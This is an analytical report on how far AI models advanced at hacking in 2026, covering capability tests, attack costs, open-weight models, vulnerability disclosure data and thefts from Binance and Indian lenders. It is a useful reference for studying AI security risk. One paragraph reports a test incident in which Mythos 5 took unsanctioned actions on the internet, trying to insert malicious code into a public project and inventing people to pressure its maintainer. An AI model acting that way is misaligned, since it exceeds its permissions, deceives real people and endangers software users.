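ExploitBench starts with a known flaw, but Anthropic's launch tests of Mythos Preview also covered the search for unknown ones. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes the general procedure. The model receives a short instruction and access to a program, reads the code, guesses where it might fail, tests the guesses and returns a report with a working exploit. Tests like these uncovered the old OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws. These examples are more convincing than planted flaws because nobody knew the answers in advance, though Anthropic picked them, which weakens the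 evidence.

### From June to December 2026

Anthropic's later models improved on Mythos Preview more gradually. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. Opus 5, released in July, was better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws, but Anthropic said it was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. This is useful for defenders, who mostly need to find flaws. In September, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its tests.

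These figures measure what a model can do without safeguards, and the public usually gets something weaker. Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, has filters that detect hacking requests and pass them to the older Opus 4.8, so its users effectively have Opus 4.8 for hacking.

In September, OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra to be the first of its models to reach "Critical" capability in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system from a general instruction. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. Starting from an ordinary user account, it also gained full control of a hardened operating system.

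The security firm Irregular tested Astra in collaboration with OpenAI, mainly on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top tier. Astra found several zero-days, one of which let it run commands on a server through a widely used database program. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's account is more alarming on that point, though the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular's most important result for this report is that Astra failed to solve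 most of the medium and hard challenges.

Three months later AISI published results from a new range called Zero Energy. The Last Ones has an attack path that its builders planted, so a model that searches long enough will find something. For Zero Energy, AISI considered the likely threats, had the security design reviewed and planted no attack path, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Any route a model finds is therefore one the designers missed, and most real networks are vulnerable for the same reason.

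GPT-6.2 Astra found a route through the range in all 12 of its attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 and that an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

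Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup mistake gave the model a head start, that no security team was watching, and that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards. The head start makes it harder to judge how secure the network was, but it doesn't explain the gap between the models if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage and still made no progress.

### What an attack costs

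Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack run on Mythos Preview costs $5,000 to $10,000, assuming it uses 100 million tokens, the same as AISI's limit. At the model's list prices, the cost falls in that range if output makes up between a quarter and three quarters of the tokens. The same run would cost about a fifth as much on Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemini 3.5, and $50 to $100 on the cheapest models, such as Grok or DeepSeek.

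AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives much lower figures: roughly $85 for a run of 100 million tokens on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. They are probably lower because a model on a long task reads the same material repeatedly, and providers charge much less for repeated input. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Anthropic's best public model, so by AISI's figures a run would cost about $425.

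At its original success rate of 3 in 10, however, Mythos Preview would need about three runs for each completed attack on The Last Ones, which would cost $17,000 to $33,000 at the higher estimate and about $1,400 at the lower one. The cheapest models look less impressive when judged by cost per completed attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro costs only $1.19 per run, but it got less far through the network than Sonnet 4.5 did, and repeating the run doesn't help if the model always stalls before the end.

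GPT-6.2 Astra has largely removed this trade-off. Its quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. It succeeded every time, so no money was spent on failed runs. All of these costs are small compared with what a ransomware gang can demand. For criminals, getting access to an unrestricted model is now a bigger obstacle than the cost of running one.

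### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models weaken that obstacle. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model and run it privately, so its developer cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model later. People can also remove its safeguards.

AISI found that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as February's Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter tasks, but only as well as the previous November's Opus 4.5 on the ranges. CAISI also found its hacking ability comparable to Opus 4.6's. Even with its safeguards intact, GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits in CAISI's tests, though it refused most requests with an obviously malicious purpose.

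The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before the spring jump. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, is a better indication of how quickly others can follow Mythos Preview. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

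Kimi K3 was much further behind at building exploits. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. It achieved arbitrary code execution with none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so with 20 on average. A criminal with Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 could probably have automated much of an attack on a poorly maintained network, but would have needed other help to build a working exploit from a newly released browser patch.

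If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open model would match September's GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. This is an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open models will reproduce the recent jumps. Still, a bank planning its upgrades for the end of 2027 would be unwise to count on a longer delay.

### What the tests leave out

AISI acknowledges that its older ranges are easier targets than real networks. They have no defenders and few defensive tools, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. On a defended network, the cumulative risk of detection grows with each step. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had an independent 5 percent chance of alerting someone who then shut the attack down, a model that never made a technical mistake would reach the end only 19 percent of the time. At 2 percent per step,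 it would succeed about half the time. Retrying also helps less on a defended network, because the first failure warns the defender.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how noisy these models are. In one part of the test, a model attacks 15 real web applications containing 110 flaws. In the other, it starts from a foothold and tries to spread through eight company-like networks with 156 machines in total. Some of the networks include antivirus software, simulated staff who react to suspicious behaviour, and honeypots, which are decoy machines meant to expose intruders. Many of the machines have no flaw to find.

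The best of the six systems, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, solved 16.1 percent of the web tasks and 31.7 percent of the network tasks. When the researchers told it the location and type of the web flaws, its web score rose to 33.0 percent, so much of the difficulty was in finding where to attack. The systems often got different results on repeated runs of the same test. They also stopped partway through longer attacks, fell for honeypots and left signs that a defender could have noticed. But they sometimes altered their attacks to get past a machine's defences, and they found a flaw the researchers were not testing for, a zero-day in a popular program.

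Those results date from June, and Astra would very likely score higher, but it's less clear that it would be better at avoiding detection. Irregular tested evasion separately, and it was the only area with essentially no progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent. If that is still true of newer models, a bank with a good monitoring team is considerably safer than the Zero Energy result implies, but a small firm with no monitoring is not.

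In July, an AISI test accidentally involved real people. Models in 10 of 122 test runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI's *Incident Report* found no evidence of real-world harm. The report also notes that AISI had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards.

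The tests also provide little evidence about old and unusual systems. Irregular uses products that anyone can buy, and Liu and colleagues deliberately chose modern company software such as wikis and AI applications. A bank's core system may contain forty years of adjustments that exist nowhere else, so a model can't have learned about them in advance. That could slow an attacker considerably. But it could also mean that nobody has looked for the flaws, and a model that can read unfamiliar code may not be slowed for long.

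A model completes The Last Ones once it controls the network. To steal money from a bank, an intruder with that control would still have to learn how that bank approves payments, send one that looks normal to staff and fraud checks, and move the money on before anyone reverses the transfer. None of these tests measures those steps. Extortion requires much less, because a gang that controls a network can lock the files and demand payment to unlock them. The test results are therefore more direct evidence about ransomware than about theft from accounts.

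## What public records of flaws, fixes and attacks show since April 2026

Controlled tests of AI models use systems that nobody depends on, so researchers studying software in real use have to rely on public records: the CVE list, software makers' patch announcements, and catalogues of flaws that attackers have used. Since April 2026, the biggest software makers have published several times as many flaws as before. The number of their flaws seen in attacks has hardly changed so far, but the data cover only a few months and include very little on whether anyone installed the patches.

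### A surge in published flaws

Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (2026) lists 164 flaws fixed in April, 120 in May, 200 in June, 570 in July, 400 in August and 974 in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, puts October's total at about 1,400, compared with about 170 a year earlier. In July, Microsoft warned customers to expect more patches because it was using AI agents to look for flaws.

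These totals are approximate. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, counts 1,093 flaws in Microsoft's November update, while Muncaster (2026), in *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws*, counts 1,235. The difference of 142 is more than the total number of flaws in Microsoft's May update.

Other counts rose too. Across all software, Aldasoro and colleagues found about seven critical CVEs a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Their data stop on 18 May, before the largest increases. They also found that monthly security fixes in Firefox rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The research group Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 large software makers and open-source projects in June, and 2,500 in July. The highest monthly count before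 the announcement was about 490.

None of these numbers measures danger. A flaw that Microsoft publishes in October was already in Windows in September, and the patch removes it for everyone who installs the update. So a higher count can mean that software is getting safer, at least for people who update promptly. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that the count also depends on how much software there is and how many people are looking for flaws.

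Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that older models could have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for the search, as Anthropic did through its usage credits. The best evidence for this comes from curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over the code. Of the five problems Mythos Preview then reported, one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low.

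Severity scores are a limited guide to which flaws attackers use. November's Microsoft update included 63 critical flaws, but Greig (2026), in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*, reports that the only flaw Microsoft knew had been attacked had a middling score of 6.5. The flaw was in the email program Outlook, where opening a malicious message file could give an attacker information for logging in as the user. A researcher working with Claude had found it.

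### What became of Anthropic's findings

On 22 May, Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks of Project Glasswing. Most of the partners' findings were still secret because the flaws had not yet been patched, so outsiders could not check the figure.

Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these severe findings by then. They judged 1,587 (91%) to be real flaws and 1,094 (62%) to be as serious as the model had rated them. The other 38% were either false or less serious.

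Maintainers seem to rate flaws as less severe than Claude does. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), of the security firm VulnCheck, compared ratings for flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that both had scored. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Garrity also found that the total had grown to 26,153 suspected flaws by September, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes at the time, and Garrity could not reconcile the two counts of fixes.

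Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about so many findings and so few patches, and objected to being asked to take the company's word. Ordinary causes explain part of the gap. In May, much of the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws had not yet passed, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. In Anthropic's November totals, about seven in eight reported flaws still had no known patch.

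Companies can patch flaws faster in code they own. According to Anthropic, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks because they did not have to wait for a volunteer to review each one.

### Firms with the model and firms without it

The software makers might have published more flaws in 2026 even without Mythos Preview. Mosk tries to isolate its effect by comparing 13 firms that had early access (the 12 launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that could not get it. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models seven months before the launch, so the ban was not a response to Mythos Preview. Many of the Chinese firms make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems.

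The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a firm with access went from 30 flaws a month to 90, while a firm without it went from 10 to 15. The first firm's count tripled and the second's rose by half. Tripling is twice as much growth as rising by half, so the method credits access with a doubling. Mosk's equation makes this comparison for all 280 firms at once:

log(1 + Nᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β × (Glasswingᵢ × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ

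Here N is the number of flaws published in month t for firm i's products. The term α is the firm's usual level, so the equation compares Microsoft with its own past rather than with a small router maker, and δ accounts for anything that affected every firm that month. The part in brackets is one for a Glasswing firm once it has access and zero otherwise, so β is the extra growth that came with access, and ε is what remains unexplained. Taking logarithms turns differences into proportional growth, and adding one lets the equation include months with no flaws, since zero has no logarithm.

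For October 2025 to September 2026, β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures by firms with access rose by about 120 percent relative to those by the Chinese firms. That is about 36 extra flaws a month for the average Glasswing firm, which disclosed 29 a month before the launch.

The plain average rose far more, from 29 to 116. The main estimate is lower partly because it gives each firm equal weight, and flaw counts grew fastest at the biggest firms. Microsoft went from about 100 flaws a month before the launch to 592 a month in June to September, and Google went from 70 to 671, while the Linux Foundation's count barely changed. When Mosk models the counts directly, which gives large firms more influence, the estimated rise is about 210 percent.

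All of this assumes that the two groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without Project Glasswing. Nobody can observe that, but Mosk runs several checks that would probably show if this assumption were badly wrong.

| Comparison | Estimated change in disclosures |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, against 267 Chinese firms | about +120% |
| Letting the Glasswing firms follow their own earlier trend | +99% |
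| Against only the 27 Chinese firms that Mosk identifies by name | about +90% |
| Separating out the period after Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February | +63% |
| Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | +40% |
| Placebo: pretending the launch happened in April 2025 | −3% |

The placebo test is reassuring because it shows essentially no effect when nothing happened. Most of the gap between the 40 and 120 percent estimates may come from the shorter period behind the 40 percent figure. The gap would otherwise be worrying, because the 40 percent figure comes from a comparison with other big Western companies, which resemble Microsoft and Google more closely than a Chinese router maker does. That comparison has to stop in May, before Anthropic widened access in June. Against the Chinese firms, the estimates for the first two months of access are also modest, about 27 and 68 percent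 relative to February, and the larger increases come later.

The check involving Opus 4.6 is harder to dismiss. American firms could use that public model from February and Chinese firms could not, and a rise of about 57 percent dates from then. Mythos Preview may have caused some of that rise, since the launch partners were already using it in March. By the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI also had newer models that the Chinese firms could not use. It seems safest to attribute the 120 percent to having the best American models, with Mythos Preview responsible for a large but uncertain part.

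The comparison would also exaggerate the effect if the Chinese authorities had begun withholding flaws in April. Mosk looked for signs of this and found none. Published flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month, and the share that independent bodies published without needing the maker's cooperation stayed at just over 60 percent.

### Better finds, similar repair times

The additional flaws were at least as serious as the earlier ones. The number with above-average potential for damage rose about two and a half times, more than the total did. The number that a stranger can use over the internet without a password roughly doubled, as did the number that take some understanding of a program's purpose to find, such as a missing permission check. This last increase matters because AI tools had mostly been known for finding memory mistakes, which show up when the program crashes.

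The firms don't seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports. The median time between a flaw receiving its identifier and appearing in public fell from 75 days before the firms had access to 22 days afterwards. Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32, which accounts for about a third of the overall rise.

Mosk also tested whether finding more flaws slowed the fixing of them, using flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to software makers and records the dates. The Glasswing firms did not become measurably slower, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. For major Linux distributions, the median time from a flaw's publication to a distributed fix stayed at one day.

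These data include a flaw only once somebody has published it. An overwhelmed company could therefore keep fixing its published flaws at the old speed while unpublished ones piled up. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra published flaws a month across the 13 firms, far fewer than the 10,000 severe ones that Anthropic and its partners had found by late May. The two figures cover different groups of organisations, but the gap is large enough to suggest a considerable backlog.

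### Where the outside researchers went

Large software makers also run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for each valid report of a flaw. These researchers had no access to Mythos Preview and suddenly had to compete with company teams that did. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers and teams credited in 2024 with finding at least one flaw.

Researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch than researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code, and they were as likely as before to be active in any given month. Few people find flaws often, so these percentages reflect small numbers. A researcher who had done more than half of their work on Glasswing code reported about one fewer flaw there every two years. The decline may have started before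 the launch, because the monthly figures were already drifting down in 2025.

Newcomers more than made up for the experienced researchers who shifted their work elsewhere. Outside reports to the Glasswing firms tripled overall, mostly from people with no credits in 2024. Public AI models may have helped these newcomers get started, but Mosk's data cannot confirm it. Aldasoro and colleagues note that most bounty programmes are cutting rewards, which could push more of the experienced researchers elsewhere. This shift might modestly benefit banks, which use a lot of software from firms outside the launch group, because some skilled researchers are now spending more time on that software.

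### Attacks on the newly published flaws

Before the launch, attackers used 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms.

The share of published flaws that attackers use can fall because attackers use fewer flaws or because firms publish more. For example, if attackers use 6 of 400 published flaws, the share is 1.5 percent. If firms then publish 800 and attackers still use 6, the share drops to 0.75 percent. Mosk's data fit this second pattern. The Glasswing firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months, both before and after the launch.

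So the extra flaws were mostly ones that attackers were not using. This is good news, because publishing thousands more flaws could have given attackers thousands of new ways to break in. But it doesn't show that AI took flaws away from attackers. If it had, the number of zero-days, which Mosk defines as flaws already under attack when they became public, should have dropped, and it did not. It may be too early to see a drop, since attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch. These firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect.

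The numbers are small, so Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacked flaws but not a moderate rise, and calls the fall in the share suggestive rather than established. Meanwhile, the number of Glasswing flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in step with disclosures. A public forecasting system also rated the new flaws about as likely to be attacked as earlier ones. Attackers had the material to do more than they did, which fits the idea that they have been short of people or time. If so, AI could also ease that shortage, and attacks could then rise.

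Other sources report similar findings. In August, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI, 2026) reported a surge in reported and fixed bugs without an equivalent rise in exploited zero-days. Satnam Narang of the security firm Tenable says in CyberScoop (2026) that AI is "creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles". In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI help and evidence of attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for flaws in general. Of the 126 published CVEs that Garrity traced to Anthropic, only one, the Ghost flaw, had been used in attacks.

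Some evidence points the other way. The security firm Rapid7 (2026) announced that newly exploited flaws had jumped by up to 40 percent in the second quarter of 2026, but its headline describes a jump from 8 to 40 percent, and it is hard to tell what the figure measures. Rapid7's annual report has clearer numbers. Attackers used 146 newly published severe flaws in 2025, up from 71 in 2024, though that increase came before Mythos Preview.

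All such counts miss attacks that nobody noticed or reported. A criminal attack that locks a hospital's files will soon appear in the statistics, but one in which a government uses a zero-day to hide inside a payment network may not appear for years.

### How soon attacks follow publication

Garrity's figures for the first half of 2026 are the newest broad data on how quickly attacks follow a flaw's publication. They cover 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first emerged in that period. The median time from publication to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. The share of flaws already under attack by publication day fell from 28.9 to 23.4 percent.

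The median time from publication to attack fell by a third, but the number of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication was about 200, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. Part of the fall could come from the rise in published flaws rather than from faster attackers. When software makers publish many more flaws, a larger share of known flaws is new, so the ones attackers use tend to be newer even if nobody works faster. The total number of newly attacked flaws rose by 10 percent from the previous six months, while published CVEs rose by 45 percent.

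These medians cover only the small minority of flaws that attackers use, and they vary widely depending on which flaws are counted. For flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026, Mosk finds a median of zero days for the Glasswing firms' products, six days for those of the large non-Chinese firms and 175 days for those of the Chinese firms. The last figure is probably so high mainly because attacks on Chinese routers and cameras take longer to be reported. An 80-day median therefore doesn't mean that users have 80 days to install a patch, especially for Windows or a browser.

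Mosk could not measure whether AI has shortened the delay between publication and attack for the Glasswing firms' flaws, because only five of the flaws from the months after the launch had a first recorded attack within the 90 days after publication. Garrity's data end in June, before the strongest models were released and before most of Microsoft's surge. All of these figures could easily miss a real change in attackers' speed since April.

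### Who installs the patches, and when

Software makers usually publish the date they fix a flaw, but organizations such as hospitals and banks usually don't disclose when they install the fix. Researchers therefore know in detail when fixes are released but have to guess at much of what happens afterward, even though users' risk of attack depended heavily on how quickly they installed the fixes.

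The evidence is limited, but Tenable, drawing on its own data and Verizon's 2026 data breach report, concludes that organisations are taking longer to patch flaws that attackers already use, and that the number of flaws needing immediate attention is growing rapidly. Much of the underlying data probably predates Mythos Preview, so it describes how organisations were coping before the surge in flaws. Having several times as many flaws to patch is unlikely to have made them faster, though fear of AI-assisted attackers might have made some try harder.

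Official deadlines show how quickly governments want flaws patched, not how quickly it happens. Garrity notes that a 2026 directive from the US agency CISA calls for patching especially dangerous flaws in as little as three days. CISA gave federal agencies until the end of the month, or nearly three weeks, to patch November's Outlook flaw, which attackers were already using.

Outsiders can scan the internet for machines that still run a vulnerable version, as Garrity did for flaws first attacked in 2026. This works for websites and equipment at the edge of a network, but it reveals little about a ledger or payment server deep inside a bank's network, where a delayed patch could matter more.

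The workload has not grown as fast as the number of flaws. A single Windows update can fix hundreds of flaws, so the person installing September's release did not have to fix its 723 Windows flaws one by one. But the more changes an update contains, the more could interfere with other programs, and the more a careful bank has to test. Stanciuc says that bank executives and the National Security Agency privately blamed rushed fixes for outages in November.

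### Banks in the public record

The CVE list has no entries from January 2024 to September 2026 for six of the largest American banks: JPMorganChase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. Their software does have flaws, but the list exists mainly to tell people who run a product that they need to update it. When a bank fixes a payment program that only it runs, nobody else needs to install the fix, and the bank has good reasons not to disclose the flaw.

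JPMorganChase therefore appears in Mosk's study as a firm with zero flaws both before and after it got the model. Leaving it out raises the main estimate from about 120 to 134 percent. The other five banks are in the group of large firms without access, although Reuters' reporting suggests that four of them had access. Their counts would be zero in either group. The study cannot show whether Mythos Preview helped any bank find flaws in its own code.

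The record is much more useful for the software that banks buy. Mosk's combined figures for Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and Cisco, whose products are common in large banks, rose eightfold, from about 200 flaws a month before the launch to 1,630 a month from June to September. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, accounts for the largest part of the rise, going from 28 a month to 719. No bank uses everything these companies sell, and some of the flaws will be in products that banks rarely use. Still, a bank's security team has far more notices to read than in March, and has to work out which of them apply.

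Flaws in shared code can also let attackers target a bank's customers without breaking into the bank's own computers. Mythos Preview found such a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. According to Anthropic, an attacker could have forged the certificate a device uses to check that it has reached the right website, and set up a fake bank site that looked entirely genuine. The library's developers have patched the flaw, but devices remain exposed until they get the update.

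## Reported attacks on banks, payment firms and exchanges

Accounts of individual thefts show whether anyone lost money, which counts of flaws and patches don't. Three from the autumn of 2026 have enough detail to compare: a $6.3 billion theft from a cryptocurrency exchange, a string of thefts from small Indian lenders, and a group of unauthorised payments in India that went through the victims' own approval procedures. AI played some part in each, but none of the published accounts describes attackers using AI to find a new flaw.

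### The Binance theft

Binance is the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, where customers buy, sell and store digital currencies. Thieves took $6.34 billion from it on 29 October 2026, according to *Binance attackers used fake job interviews to pull off $6.3 billion crypto heist* (Moon, 2026). It may be the largest financial theft ever. Binance published an initial account on 3 November, and two news stories describe the sequence of events: *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story with the sum converted to Singapore dollars, and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

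In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which store and trade its crypto, searched online for a developer tool and downloaded a copy that the hackers had tampered with. A person familiar with the case told Reuters that the hackers had advertised the fake so that it appeared above the real tool in search results. Binance noticed the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the hackers had learned what the engineer's job was and who else was on the team.

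In September, the hackers used a recruitment site to approach a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Their contact claimed to direct projects for a firm they had invented. The engineer went through several interviews, one of them by video with the firm's fake chief executive, and then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the hackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two wallet developers' machines. Nine days later they used credentials stolen from one developer to run a malicious script from the other's machine against the service that authorises transfers out of the wallets.

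The hackers took 233.46 million units of the currency XRP from five internet-connected wallets in four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. An internal alert went off and Binance suspended withdrawals, but that did not stop every transfer. Having to work out new procedures for revoking the hackers' authorisations also slowed Binance down. The last transfer left nearly four hours after the first. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the total, and Binance promised to cover all customer losses.

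Two days after the theft from Binance, the FBI said in a statement that North Korea "was responsible" (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The US Secret Service agreed, and both named a hacking group called TraderTraitor. North Korea denies the accusation. The FBI had already blamed the same group for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and nearly $300 million from the crypto company KelpDAO in April 2026 (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

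The account of how the hackers got in is less certain, because it comes mainly from Binance. The company first blamed a single engineer's laptop and later found "additional points of breach". Its chief executive, Richard Teng, said the hackers had destroyed their tools and traces as they went. The published sequence of events is plausible and detailed, but it is based only on evidence the hackers failed to erase.

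Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new thing about the attack was the victim's AI. The rest was a poisoned software tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, partly supports this. He told Reuters that experts have warned about North Korean fake job interviews for years. Segal's company makes a product that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so it has some interest in drawing attention to fake interviews.

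Segal's argument shows that hackers could have done all this without a model, but not that they did. Inventing a company and keeping up several rounds of interviews takes work, and a model can help with much of it. Binance said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026. If each of 58 attempts had a 2 percent chance of success (an invented figure), the chance of at least one success would be 69 percent. With twice as many attempts it would be 90 percent, even if the attempts were no cleverer. AI may help groups like TraderTraitor most by letting them make more attempts, which would be very hard to see in an account of the one that worked.

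The step involving the internal AI tool is the least clear, because neither news story explains what the tool did. Companies often let such tools read internal documents, run code or connect to other systems, and an intruder who takes over an employee's account may get the same access. If something like that happened at Binance, AI increased the risk by giving the hackers another way to move around inside the company. Banks that are giving their staff AI tools face the same risk, regardless of how well the models find software flaws.

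The thieves' method of getting in would probably also work against a bank, since banks employ engineers who download tools and look for new jobs too. Getting the money out would be harder because a bank that receives a suspicious payment can usually hold it, whereas Greig reports that several decentralised crypto platforms said they could not stop anyone from making transactions. The four minutes the thieves spent with the wallets are therefore a poor guide to how quickly someone could empty a bank.

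### Small lenders in India

The strongest official claims that criminals used AI to steal from financial firms come from India. In April 2026 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued a high-severity warning about AI tools that can look for flaws and launch attacks by themselves. At that point the agency described a risk and reported no harm, according to the OECD's *India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

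Attacks had caused losses by the autumn. On 9 October, CERT-In warned financial firms about a campaign, and it updated the warning in early November. Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) lists the targets as non-bank lenders, digital lending platforms, other fintech firms, payment processors and crypto exchanges. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that the agency calls the group behind the campaign Crafty Falcon.

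A second government body, the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), said in an advisory that the attackers got in through unpatched software or badly configured servers that anyone could reach from the internet (quoted in The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). They then targeted the systems that pay out funds automatically. The money went to mule accounts, which criminals use to receive stolen funds, at several banks. The attackers quickly withdrew it or sent it on through two of India's ordinary transfer systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* (2026).

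Ranjan (2026) reports in *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud* that I4C said the criminals were using AI agents to break in, take the money and erase the evidence. CERT-In named several penetration-testing tools (programs meant for authorised break-in tests) that Crafty Falcon had used to automate the work. Naming the tools makes the claim more credible than a general mention of AI would, because an investigator can find a particular tool on a server or recognise its traffic.

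The agency also said that such tools had cut the time between the first break-in and the final damage from days to a few hours. Suppose a small lender looks for intruders once a day. A three-day attack has to get past three checks, but a three-hour attack that starts at a random time has only a one in eight chance of meeting one. Attackers benefit from this speed even without a new flaw or a better exploit.

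The loss estimates are rough and come from newspapers. On 29 October the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) put the losses at more than ₹300 crore (3 billion rupees, or roughly $30 million) and said the attackers had picked small lenders with weak security. On 16 November Madhyamam (2026), another Malayalam newspaper, gave the same figure for the previous three months. Both newspapers were probably repeating one estimate, though the thefts may have nearly stopped between the two reports. Mathrubhumi also called the hackers Chinese, but the name Crafty Falcon is only a label and doesn't establish who they are.

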